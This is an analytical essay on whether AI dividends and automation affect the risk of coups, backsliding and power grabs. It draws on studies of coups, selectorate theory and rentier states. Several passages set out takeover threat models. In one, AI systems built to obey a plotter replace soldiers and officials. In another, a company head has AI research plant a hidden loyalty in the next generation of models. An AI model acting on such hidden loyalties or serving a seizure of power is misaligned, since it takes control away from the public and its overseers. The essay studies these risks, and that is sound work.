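Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that poverty made coups much more likely. Each coup also made another more likely. They allowed for the possibility that coups cause poverty, but found little sign that coups slowed later growth. An article in The Globalist reports, apparently from the same study, that each doubling of income per person reduced the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. At that rate, a country eight times as rich as another would face between 3% and 22% of the poorer country's risk.

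Between 1950 and 1990, a democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, had a 12% chance of breaking down in a given year, while no democracy with an income above $7,000 broke down. These figures come from research by Adam Przeworski, Fernando Limongi and two colleagues on how long democracies survive, and are reproduced in *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003).

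Przeworski and Limongi suggested that people care less about extra income as they get richer, so the losers of an election have less reason to fight for control of everything. This argument holds only if each doubling of income adds less satisfaction than the one before. If every doubling added the same amount, a faction that could raise its share from half the national income to all of it would gain as much satisfaction in a rich country as in a poor one. Boix and Stokes add that if extra income kept its full value as people got richer, ruling a rich country as a dictator would be worth much more than ruling a poor one. AI could increase the value of ruling even further.

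The record of rich democracies is also less informative than it looks. Of the 20 countries that had incomes above $4,000 when they entered the data, 17 were already democracies, and all 17 stayed democratic. They may have shared other advantages, such as older institutions. The data contain 644 yearly observations of democracies with incomes above $7,000. Even if each year were an independent trial, a record of no breakdowns would be consistent with a risk of almost 0.5% a year, or about one chance in five over half a century.

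Boix and Stokes mainly dispute Przeworski and Limongi's claim that rising incomes do not turn dictatorships into democracies. They also extended the data back to 1850 and found that income protected existing democracies much less before the Second World War. The number of democracies fell by more than half between 1925 and the war. Over the whole period, extra income did little to stabilise democracies that were already rich, so AI growth alone might not make a wealthy country much safer.

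Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a researcher can find support for many of them by choosing what else to control for. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, tested 66 of these causes on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011. The data include 465 attempted coups, about half of them successful. The researchers ran more than three million regressions with different combinations of factors and counted how often each factor was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so strong an association. Income per person was significant in only 22% of the regressions that allowed for differences between regions, and in 38% of those that compared each country with itself over time.

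They point out that a factor can fail such a strict test and still matter. Every regression controlled for whether the country had already had a coup. If poverty had caused that earlier coup, the estimated effect of the earlier coup would include some of poverty's effect.

### Recessions

Recent growth, unlike income, passed the robustness test. It was significant in 79% of the regional regressions and 69% of the comparisons over time. Countries in these data averaged about one attempted coup every 21 years, a risk of roughly 5% a year. When growth was 10 percentage points lower, the next year's risk was about 1.8 percentage points higher.

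Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, report a larger effect across 89 countries between 1950 and 1982. A recession raised the probability of a coup attempt the following year by 47%. That would also raise a 5% risk to about 7%, but usually after a smaller shock, since most recessions are much milder than a 10-point drop in growth. Income level had only a weak effect.

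A country might also go into recession because investors expect a coup. Kim (2016), which Gassebner and colleagues review, used a two-stage method to try to isolate changes in growth that the prospect of a coup could not have caused. Across 148 countries between 1960 and 2005, slow growth still made coups more likely.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a recession tempts the rich to stage a coup because they have less income to lose in the disorder. Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, explain why recessions lead to coups without relying on taxes. In their model, an autocrat takes income from the economy on behalf of the elite, and bad rulers do more damage in taking it than good ones. After a bad year, citizens cannot tell whether they have had bad luck or have a bad ruler, and they may revolt if they suspect the ruler. Members of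 the elite then replace him with one of their own, against whom citizens have no evidence yet. Dorsch and Maarek find that popular unrest did make coups more likely in sub-Saharan Africa, using a method meant to separate cause from effect.

A dividend that continued through a recession might prevent a coup of this kind, since people with steady incomes have less reason to turn on their ruler. The motive in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would remain, because the rich would still be paying for the dividend. A dividend financed from AI profits could also fall in a bad year. Casper (2015), another study in the review, found more coups in countries borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. Casper argues that the loan conditions left governments less able to hand out benefits to the elite, which suggests that cutting a benefit can be dangerous even if the benefit had done little to secure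 loyalty.

All these studies measure growth in national income per person, which has usually risen and fallen along with most people's earnings. AI could change that if output grew rapidly while many people lost their jobs. We cannot tell from the historical data whether officers in such a country would behave as they do in a boom or in a recession.

### Inequality, coups and elected leaders

Christian Houle, whose earlier work linked inequality to the failure of democracies, examined its link to coups in a 2016 study. According to Gassebner and colleagues' summary, he studied 128 countries between 1960 and 2008 and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, the income share of the richest 1%, and the share of manufacturing income that went to the owners of capital. More unequal countries had more coups on all three measures, and the results were significant at the 1% level.

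Gassebner and colleagues did not find this result in their own regressions. The Gini coefficient was significant in only 7% of the regional regressions and 13% of the comparisons over time. In the regional regressions, the average association was slightly in the opposite direction. Houle may still be right, but a result that depends so much on which other variables a researcher includes is a weak reason to expect a dividend to prevent coups.

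If the rich used coups mainly to escape redistribution, coups should be more common where taxes are higher. Slater, Smith and Nair found that they were less common there, using data from 139 countries between 1972 and 2007. However, a state strong enough to collect taxes may also be strong enough to control its army, so this finding does not mean that taxing AI companies would make a coup less likely.

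The evidence that inequality encourages backsliding by elected leaders is stronger. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, identified 23 episodes of backsliding in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020. They counted an episode only when a government escaped control both by voters and civil society and by courts and legislatures. Their simplest model estimates a country's risk of backsliding in a given year from its Gini coefficient alone, on a scale from 0 to 100. The predicted risk was 4% for Sweden (Gini 26.4), 8.4% for the United States (38.4) and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

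These percentages count every year of an episode, and the average episode lasted nine years. A country with an 8.4% chance of being in a backsliding episode in a given year therefore has only about a 1% chance that one will begin that year. Income per person made a clear difference only when Rau and Stokes also allowed for the general increase in backsliding over time, and even then inequality mattered more.

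The model uses incomes after taxes and transfers, so an AI dividend would count as income. If a country as unequal as the United States taxed all income by a further 20% and divided the proceeds equally, its Gini coefficient would fall by a fifth, from 38.4 to 30.7, and the model's estimate of its risk of backsliding would be about 5%. But if AI had first raised the coefficient to 48, the same dividend would only bring it back to 38.4. The wealth share of the richest 1% predicted backsliding slightly better than income inequality did, and a dividend might leave that share almost unchanged. Spreading the ownership of AI companies would reduce it directly.

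All of this assumes that inequality causes backsliding. Rau and Stokes think backsliding is unlikely to cause inequality, but something else, such as a history of corruption, could cause both. Their main models also compare different countries, and South Africa could be at greater risk than Sweden for many reasons that would remain if it adopted Sweden's distribution of income. Ansell and Samuels (2018) argue that cross-country evidence does not clearly show that inequality damages the quality of democracy. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s without any improvement in its democracy, while Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. Two countries cannot settle the question, but they give reason to doubt that redistribution would quickly lower the risk.

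Rau and Stokes suggest that inequality polarises voters and makes them cynical about institutions, which helps leaders who attack those institutions. If they are right, a dividend that made incomes more equal would protect democracy by changing whom people vote for. Unlike the deterrent in the colonel's calculation, this would work even if what it takes to win each officer's support for a coup stayed the same.

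### Joining the side that will win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups as a problem of coordination among soldiers, drawing largely on Ghana's many coups. He argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do and joins the side he expects to win. This is why plotters hurry to capture a radio station. If they announce that they already control the country, and soldiers think that other soldiers believe it, resistance stops and the plotters gain control.

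The colonel's calculation left out what the plotters might do to people who refuse to help. Consider a lieutenant who cannot affect the result. He loses K if he joins a coup that fails, gains B if he joins one that succeeds, and loses J if he stays loyal and the coup succeeds. He does better by joining if he thinks the chance of success is above

K/(K + B + J).

If K is 6, B is 1 and J is 3, he joins when he puts the chance of success above 60%. A dividend worth 1 leaves that threshold unchanged if a successful coup would end the dividend for everyone and a failed one would leave it alone, because his choice does not affect whether he gets the money. If the government would also stop paying convicted plotters, the threshold rises to 64%. It falls to 58% if the government would still do that but the plotters, after a successful coup, would let their supporters keep the dividend and take it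 from those who resisted. A convincing broadcast that raised his estimate of success from 30% to 80% would affect his decision far more than any of these changes.

Military spending provides a rough test of whether soldiers' material stakes deter coups, and it offers little support for the idea that money alone keeps armies loyal. Gassebner and colleagues list six earlier studies that looked at spending per soldier, and only one found a clear effect. In their own regional regressions, spending per soldier was significant in only 5% of cases, about as often as expected by chance. The test is rough because the measure includes the cost of weapons, and because governments that fear a coup may pay their soldiers more, which would hide any deterrent effect.

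Events that reveal what other people think of the government have been better predictors of coups. Government crises were significant in 98% of the regional regressions. Wig and Rod (2016), also in the review, found that coups against dictators were more likely after riots or protests that followed an election. Dorsch and Maarek describe a theory by Casper and Tyson in which protests give members of the elite a signal they can all see, which makes it easier for them to act together. A recession could work the same way, since every officer knows the others have noticed it.

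These patterns fit Singh's theory but do not prove it, because a crisis or a recession also gives officers a grievance. The number of separate forces in an army predicted almost nothing, which seems to count against the theory, since dividing an army into rival forces should make coordination harder. But rulers who fear coups are the most likely to divide their armies, so the comparison may hide a real effect.

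A dividend could still deter a coup if it changed how soldiers expected one another to act. An officer who knows that her colleagues are content, and that they know she is too, has reason to expect a plot to fail, unless the plotters can convince everyone that the payments will continue after the coup.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

None of these studies tests an AI dividend, and prosperity was not randomly assigned to countries. Most countries that became rich also acquired schools, courts and professional armies, and any of these might explain why they had fewer coups. Meyersson, who studies how coups affect development, notes that weak institutions, social conflict and a politically powerful military can both raise the risk of a coup and hold back development. Gassebner and colleagues found that coups were less common where the law protected property well. They suggest that weak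 property rights make control of the state more profitable, because whoever holds it can take what others own. A dividend would give people income without necessarily bringing the institutions that have usually come with prosperity.

Also, officers in poor countries carried out most recorded coups. Gassebner and colleagues count only attempts by the military or other elites within the state, so their data would leave out the head of an AI company who used its systems to take over a government.

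In rich democracies, elected leaders are now a more common danger than generals. Singh's theory fits their power grabs less well, since there may be no single night when everyone has to choose a side. Rau and Stokes's 23 episodes included 68 national elections, so voters had repeated chances to remove the leader. Material stakes could matter more in such a slow contest than in an overnight coup, but they could also help the leader if voters believed he was the one protecting their dividend.

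The historical evidence suggests paying close attention to what officers could learn about one another's intentions during a military coup in a country with advanced AI. Communications that a plotter could not shut down or fake might do more to stop him than a larger dividend. They would help only while he needed officers, because AI systems built to obey him would carry out his orders regardless of who seemed likely to win.

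## How many supporters a ruler must pay

Officers may wait to see which side is winning, but a plotter can also pay them to join his side. Selectorate theory is about how the number of supporters a ruler needs affects what he must pay them and what is left for everyone else. It focuses mainly on conflict between a ruler and the rivals who want his job, rather than between rich and poor.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the model, and the same four political scientists applied it much more widely in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The model describes a country by two numbers: the size of its selectorate, S, and the size of the winning coalition the ruler needs, W. The selectorate might be the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state.

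A ruler can reward this coalition with private goods, such as bribes and state monopolies, which only its members receive. He can also provide public goods, such as fair courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. Suppose he has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. If he needs 10 supporters, he can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If he needs more than 50, each share falls below $20, and they will prefer the public good. The theory therefore predicts that rulers who need broad support will govern better, even if they are just as selfish as other rulers.

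### Why supporters fear a new ruler

A challenger can offer to spend everything the state has on the people who bring him to power. But once in office, he will choose his long-term supporters from the whole selectorate and prefer people with an affinity for him, which in the model can mean anything from friendship to a shared ideology. Nobody knows who these people are until he takes over, so each of his helpers has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. The present ruler has already chosen the people he prefers, so they can expect to keep their places.

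Supporters are thus cheapest to keep when the ruler needs few people and can choose them from many. A party boss who needs ten officials from thousands of ambitious party members can easily replace any of the ten, and the officials know that a new boss could replace them too. In a junta of 20 officers where the leader needs ten, each officer has an even chance of a place under the next leader, so he has less to fear from a change of leader.

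Supporters also have to worry about their current ruler, because he can keep more for himself if he needs fewer of them. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) describes how Saddam Hussein reduced his coalition in July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq. He called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 alleged conspirators one at a time. Guards took them away, and the remaining officials cheered him. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

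If supporters knew in advance who would survive a purge, the survivors in a small coalition might welcome it, since they would share the money among fewer people. Members of a large coalition have more to lose, because they rely mostly on public goods, and a ruler with fewer supporters would provide fewer of them. In a talk transcribed in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita argues that coups and revolutions therefore occur in countries whose coalitions are below a certain size.

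### The ruler's minimum payment

A simplified version of the model, with only private goods, shows how much a ruler has to pay. Suppose the state has revenue R every year and the ruler pays each supporter z a year. People value every extra dollar equally and discount the future by a factor of δ per year. An income of 1 a year, starting next year, is worth k = δ/(1 − δ) today. If δ is 0.9, k is 9.

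A supporter who stays loyal receives z this year and every year after, which is worth z + kz. If she joins the challenger, she receives an equal share of the whole revenue now, R/W, and has a W/S chance of receiving z in later years. She stays if

z + kz ≥ R/W + k(W/S)z.

Multiplying by W and rearranging gives the least that the ruler must spend on all his supporters together:

R/(1 + k(1 − W/S)).

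The same result follows from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's condition for a ruler's survival if we remove public goods and assume that people value money in this simple way.

A ruler with a revenue of 100 and a coalition of 10 has to spend about 10 in a one-party state with 1,000 party members, where W/S is 0.01. Each supporter gets about 1 a year and turns down a challenger's immediate offer of 10, because accepting it would almost certainly end her income. In the junta of 20 officers, where W/S is 0.5, the ruler has to spend about 18. If the challenger's helpers could be certain of keeping their places, the ruler would have to spend the full 100.

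These figures depend heavily on how much people care about the future. If δ were 0.5, k would be 1 and the ruler of the one-party state would have to spend about 50 instead of 10. A ruler known to be dying has a similar problem, because his supporters can't count on him for future payments.

Besides leaving out public goods, the simplified formula covers only coalitions of up to about half the selectorate. In the original model, a ruler who needs a larger coalition relies on preventing the challenger from gathering enough supporters. Both versions treat members of the selectorate as interchangeable. But a general whose troops are loyal to him, or the only engineer who understands a company's security system, has a much better chance than W/S of keeping a place under a new ruler. Keeping such people loyal would cost more than the formula suggests.

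### How well the theory fits the data

Most tests of the theory measure what governments provide, not what supporters would accept to change sides. The 2003 book reported that countries with larger coalitions had better health, more education, more civil liberties and faster economic growth. But these countries are usually democracies, and democracy might produce these benefits for reasons other than coalition size.

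The paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a serious error in how the book dealt with this problem. The book controlled only for the part of a country's democracy score that W and S could not predict, rather than for the score itself. It therefore attributed to coalition size any effect that coalition size shared with democracy, as if it had left democracy out altogether. When Clarke and Stone used the actual scores, 33 of the 70 results they checked no longer supported the theory. Of these, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five were significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years of life expectancy was more than four times too high.

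Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

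Part of the disagreement is about what W measures. The 2003 book derived it from standard measures of democracy, so controlling for democracy can remove some of W's own effect, while leaving democracy out overstates that effect. The measures were also very rough, with only five possible values for W and three for S. Clarke and Stone point out that W and W/S were almost perfectly correlated. The data therefore could not show whether a large pool of possible replacements lets a ruler pay supporters less, as the model predicts, or whether only the size of the coalition matters.

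Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later built a better measure in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). They compared it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy, and it generally did best, even within democracies alone or other regimes alone. This is good evidence that coalition size is related to policy in ways that a label such as "democracy" doesn't capture, but weaker evidence that supporters stay loyal because they fear exclusion.

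Another approach is to ask experts which groups keep a regime in power. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 1,000 country experts to estimate the size and location of the support coalitions of some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, reports that regimes with larger and more socially diverse support coalitions lasted significantly longer.

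The theory that rulers are safest with few supporters is mainly about individual rulers, so this result conflicts with it less than it appears to. A democracy can last for a century while its voters replace the head of government every few years. The experts also estimated how many people supported each regime, whereas W is the smallest number a ruler needs to stay in power, which might be 500 for a dictator whom millions support.

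W is even harder to estimate for a plotter. In a large democracy, a president may need tens of millions of votes to win office, but a president who means to ignore the next election might need only a few thousand soldiers and officials. A measure based on the country's institutions would give the first number. The second depends on who commands which units and who can shut down what, and even the plotter may misjudge it.

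### What a dividend adds to the plotter's costs

An AI dividend gives a ruler's supporters more to lose by helping a challenger. Suppose a country has 1,000 people, all in the selectorate, and an annual revenue of 100. It pays everyone a dividend of 0.05 a year, using half the revenue, and everyone expects a challenger to cancel the dividend and spend the money on his helpers. Each supporter would then lose 0.05 a year by helping him, so the ruler can pay each supporter 0.05 less and still keep their loyalty.

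| Supporters needed | Ruler's minimum payments without a dividend | Ruler's minimum payments with a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 18.2 | 0 |

The dividend costs 50 in every row. When the ruler needs only 10 supporters, it saves him only 0.5, because the challenger can offer each of them far more than an ordinary citizen's dividend. When he needs 500, the dividend alone keeps them loyal, because losing it would cost each of them more than they could gain from the challenger, who can offer only 0.2 immediately and an even chance of a small income later.

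The table also shows that a selfish ruler would not pay such a dividend just to keep his supporters loyal, because paying only the coalition is always cheaper. A dividend costs more with every person who receives it, while the public good in the earlier example benefits any number of people for the same $1,000. A ruler might still pay everyone because he fears a revolt or because the law requires it.

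From the plotter's side, if each helper would lose a dividend of b a year, replacing it for W helpers costs him

W × b.

With a dividend of $20,000 a year, a plotter who needs a million helpers must pay an extra $20 billion a year. If he needs only a thousand, he must pay an extra $20 million a year. AI could reduce the number of helpers he needs, and the extra cost would fall in proportion.

This calculation assumes that the helpers expect to lose the dividend if the plot succeeds, even if the plotter promises to continue it. If they also doubt that he will keep compensating them, they will want the money in advance. With k at 9, a dividend starting this year is worth ten years' payments, or $200,000 for each helper. The plotter would then need $200 billion for a million helpers and $200 million for a thousand. Hardly anyone could raise $200 billion before controlling a state, but the main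 committee against California's wealth tax raised more than $200 million in 2026.

It also assumes that each helper could save the dividend by refusing. This is true in selectorate theory, where the ruler has no more supporters than he needs and falls if even one changes sides. In a plot with a million helpers, almost nobody has that much influence. If a soldier, like the private in the earlier calculation, adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the plot's chance of success, $200 in advance would make up for the added risk to his $200,000 dividend. A million soldiers like him would cost $200 million, a thousandth of the previous figure. The full W × b applies only to helpers who act as a group or could each stop the plot alone.

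A larger dividend also makes a successful power grab more profitable. In a country of 100 million people, the $20,000 dividend costs $2 trillion a year. A plotter who cancelled it could compensate a million helpers for their lost dividends with 1% of what he saved. Doubling the dividend would double both the compensation and the savings, so the share would still be 1%. The dividend deters him mainly because he can't spend the $2 trillion until he has won, so his helpers must either trust his promise to pay them or be paid in advance with other money.

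### If the plotter promises to keep paying

The plotter can avoid most of these costs by announcing that the dividend will continue. If his helpers believe him completely, W × b falls to zero.

Even partial trust would save the plotter a great deal of money. Suppose his potential helpers think the dividend has an 80% chance of lasting under the present government and a 75% chance under him. Each would then expect to lose $1,000 a year (5% of $20,000) by helping him, and compensating a million helpers would cost him $1 billion a year instead of $20 billion. Now suppose he promised to raise the dividend to $25,000 and they still gave him a 75% chance of paying it. They would expect $18,750 a year from him and only $16,000 from the government, so the dividend would give them a reason to help him.

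A would-be ruler's promise to keep paying everyone a dividend may be easier to believe than his promises to his helpers. Helpers have to worry that he will prefer someone else once he is in power, but the dividend does not depend on whom he prefers. He could not stop it quietly, because every soldier and official he still needed would notice on the next payment day. He also would not have to set anything up, since the office that already sends out the money could carry on as before.

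The ruler may also need the dividend to keep the public quiet. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a ruler who faces a revolt can improve public goods until people are content, or cut those that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. In their numerical example, rulers who need between 39 and 494 supporters choose the cuts, and those who need between 494 and 662 choose the improvements. Below 39, people are too poorly organised to be a threat, and above 662 they are already satisfied. A cash dividend can make people more content without making it easier for them to organise, so a ruler could keep paying it while closing newspapers.

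Still, the plotter in the example would save $2 trillion a year by breaking his promise. Helpers who look a few years ahead might expect him to cut the dividend once he felt safe, or to pay it only to people who stayed loyal. But they might also expect a hard-pressed elected government to cut it, especially if it had done so before. A government that has paid the dividend reliably through recessions and changes of party gives people more reason to defend it than one that has just announced a larger payment.

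The deterrent would also be stronger if a takeover stopped the payments even when the plotter wanted to continue them. For example, foreign banks could hold the dividend fund's assets and be legally required to freeze them after a coup. The plotter then could not promise to keep paying from those assets. He might still replace the money with revenue from domestic AI companies, if he controlled them and their systems were still running.

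## What changes when AI replaces the people rulers depend on

Dividends are a bigger obstacle to a plotter who needs a million helpers than to one who needs ten, because he has to win over more people who could lose them. If AI could do the helpers' work, a plotter might need none. The same change would weaken the poor's bargaining position with the rich, because an elite that can do without workers and soldiers has less reason to fear them.

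### What rulers have needed from people

Rulers have needed people to work and pay taxes, fight, run government offices, operate technical systems, and obey most laws without being forced.

Of the things rulers need from people, work matters most because it pays for the rest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of American output has gone to labour for over a century. A government funded by taxes on such an economy has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If AI systems produced most of the output, the government could tax their owners instead and would get little return from spending on schools.

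Even those taxes might stop raising revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and pays tax on the profits, then hires cooks and gardeners who pay tax on their wages. If the factory instead made robots that grew the family's food and ran its household, the family would sell nothing and hire nobody, so there would be no transactions to tax. To finance an AI dividend from such a household, a government would have to tax its assets.

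The need for soldiers also gave ordinary people power. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, and argues that the vote was a credible way to repay people for risking their lives. A government that replaced its soldiers with drones would not need to offer that repayment. A plotter could also act before machines had replaced the whole army. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967, and that only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

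Officials sometimes refuse orders, as in 1973, when the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let him go ahead. AI could also make existing powers more dangerous, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use.

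Engineers at an AI company are the people most likely to notice that someone has planted a hidden loyalty in a model. Once AI systems do the research, the head of the company could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him without involving any employee. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), predicts that companies will replace their staff from the bottom up, first freezing junior hiring and then laying off people at higher and higher levels. If this happens, the number of people who could expose a plot would shrink long before the last senior engineer left.

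States collect taxes and keep order mainly because most people comply without coercion, but surveillance could make coercion easier. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought AI facial recognition after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, adds that better information lets a ruler single out his opponents, which takes fewer resources than repressing everyone and provokes less anger. It also helps him tell sincere supporters from people who only pretend to support him, so he might avoid a mistake like calling the referendum that Pinochet lost.

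In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says that if AI made human labour worthless, people would lose the one valuable possession that nobody could confiscate. A government can seize a dividend or a share in a company, but even if it locks up a worker, it cannot take his ability to work and use it without him.

### Power lost with or without a plotter

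Researchers who expect rulers to lose this dependence on people disagree about what would follow. Forethought concentrates on deliberate seizures of power, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment that nobody has to plan. In their scenario, companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that let AI decide faster, and states that rely on human soldiers fall behind their rivals, so both have reason to replace people with AI. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is, while the government needs less and less from voters.

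In the milder version, people stay rich through shares or government payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI businesses also outbid them for land and energy, and even basic necessities become hard to afford.

Drago and Laine argue that once powerful people get their income from AI, they lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. They call this the "intelligence curse". Carvalho goes further and describes elites undoing public education, pensions and other twentieth-century reforms, a catastrophe he considers unlikely but worth attention.

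Hadshar thinks a mixture is likely, with some powerful people deliberately trying to gain control. She does not expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. In the future she describes, nobody has a job. Party insiders choose candidates with help from biased AI systems run by technology companies, and the candidate who offers the most generous payments wins. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

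The disagreement matters for benefit sharing because, if people lose power through thousands of separate business and government decisions, no one is plotting a power grab that a dividend could deter.

Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. If AI harms most voters, politicians who want to win elections have a reason to respond with retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology. He counts 69 democratic collapses between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. But every country in those data needed its workers, so we can't tell from them whether wealth would protect a democracy that no longer needed its workers. Boix warns that elections can correct the problem only while politicians answer to voters. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 40% of all federal campaign contributions in 2012, compared with 10–15% until the early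 1990s.

Von Knebel and Carvalho disagree about why elites shared power. Carvalho relies on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites feared revolt. Von Knebel doubts that this was the main reason, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor test, since strikes and unarmed crowds have brought down many governments. There is more direct support for the theory in evidence that revolutions abroad led to wider suffrage at home. Under either explanation, automation would weaken the motive to share power, because an elite with robot soldiers would have less to fear from a crowd and less need of recruits.

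Boix and von Knebel also disagree about whether AI wealth can move. Boix expects AI to make assets more mobile, but von Knebel compares computing power and data to oil fields. Boix is right about model weights, and von Knebel is right about data centres.

### Revolts that cannot succeed

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of 2000, the elite make concessions because a revolt would certainly succeed whenever conditions allow one. In the earlier example, an untaxed elite leaves each poor person with 0.50 a year, worth 5 in total, while a successful revolt is worth 6.5. Suppose that revolts can fail, and that failure costs each rebel 1, or two years' income. Success gains him 1.5, so he revolts only if the chance of success is above

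1/(1.5 + 1) = 40%.

At odds of 45%, the elite could prevent a revolt with a single payment of about 0.13 to each poor person, if nobody expected another chance to revolt. At 35%, they would not have to pay anything. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could therefore end the transfers by pushing the odds below the threshold, even if revolt remained possible.

However, AI also increases what people could gain by revolting. If the owners became so rich that a successful revolt would bring each person 15 instead of 1.5, and the penalty for failure stayed the same, people would revolt at any chance of success above about 6%. The owners could respond by punishing failure more harshly. Whether transfers disappear therefore depends on whether the owners' means of repression grow faster than the gains from revolt.

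The vote is also less secure than it was in the original model, which treats it as permanent. Suppose everyone expects the elite to abolish it once AI has removed the danger of revolt, returning the poor to 0.50 a year. If the vote gives the poor 0.70 a year for n years, including the present one, and they discount the future by a factor of 0.9, it is worth

5 + 2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This exceeds the 6.5 they could get by revolting now only if the vote lasts at least 14 years. If they expected it to last ten years, they would revolt immediately. So the prospect of automation could cause unrest well before automation arrives, because people would know that this was their last chance to revolt and that even the vote would not protect them afterwards. The calculation assumes that a successful revolution leaves ordinary people in control for good. If they expected the revolution's leaders to also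 use AI against them, revolt would be worth less.

An elite might prefer to wait. If the poor get an opportunity to revolt in one year out of ten on average, and AI makes revolt hopeless after ten years, there is about a 35% chance that the elite never has to concede anything.

### Coups that do little damage

The coup constraint depends on how much damage a coup does. In the earlier example, a rich man tolerates a net tax of up to 3% of his income if a coup would destroy 30% of one year's income. If his factories and data centres ran themselves and a coup destroyed just 1% of a year's income, he would gain by overthrowing any democracy that imposed a net tax above 0.1%.

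That result assumes the coup cannot fail. Suppose he pays a 2% tax and would lose everything if the coup failed. Under democracy, his present and future income after tax is worth 98 today. A successful coup that did only 1% damage would leave him with 99.9, so he should attempt it only if he is more than 98% sure of success. Even a small risk of ruin would deter him far more than the economic disruption would.

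The risk of ruin deters someone from seizing power only if others can still defeat and punish him. Workers may no longer be able to, but a rival company, a court with loyal police, or an army outside his control might.

### A winning coalition of almost nobody

The cost of replacing helpers' lost dividends, W × b, falls as a plotter needs fewer helpers. With the earlier dividend of $20,000, a plotter who needs only ten would pay $200,000 a year. If AI does all the work, this cost is zero, however large the dividend is.

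The ruler's total payments do not shrink so smoothly, and they reach zero only when he needs no supporters. By the earlier formula, a ruler with a revenue of 100 who needs ten supporters out of a thousand candidates has to spend about 10 on them. If he needs only one supporter, he still has to spend about 10, all of it on that person, because a challenger could otherwise win that person over by offering the entire revenue.

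If automation stopped just short of completion, the few people still needed could be extremely well paid. A technician whose password controls a drone fleet might demand a fortune, or use the drones to take power himself. The ruler would have good reason to automate that last job, even if a machine did it badly.

### The comparison with oil states

Rentier states provide some evidence about governments that don't depend on their people. Drago compares advanced AI to coal or oil because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them would control it. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, argues that governments would lose their incentive to look after citizens if most of their revenue came from AI. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of oil states where most people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have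 used oil revenue to give their citizens a comfortable standard of living. Von Knebel more accurately describes the Gulf governments as providing services to strengthen their hold on power. He suspects that automated autocracies of this kind could be among the most stable, because they might also be popular.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil itself keeps dictators in power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil-rich governments can keep taxes low, spend heavily on patronage and pay for stronger security forces. Boix's comparison of rich countries with and without oil exports is consistent with this finding.

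Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Many oil states had weak institutions or autocratic rulers before anyone found oil, so comparing them with other countries can exaggerate the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more dependent on natural resources. In some of their tests, resources were associated with more democracy.

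Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. When governments took over the industry, the money went to the rulers. On this view, who receives a country's wealth matters more than how much it has.

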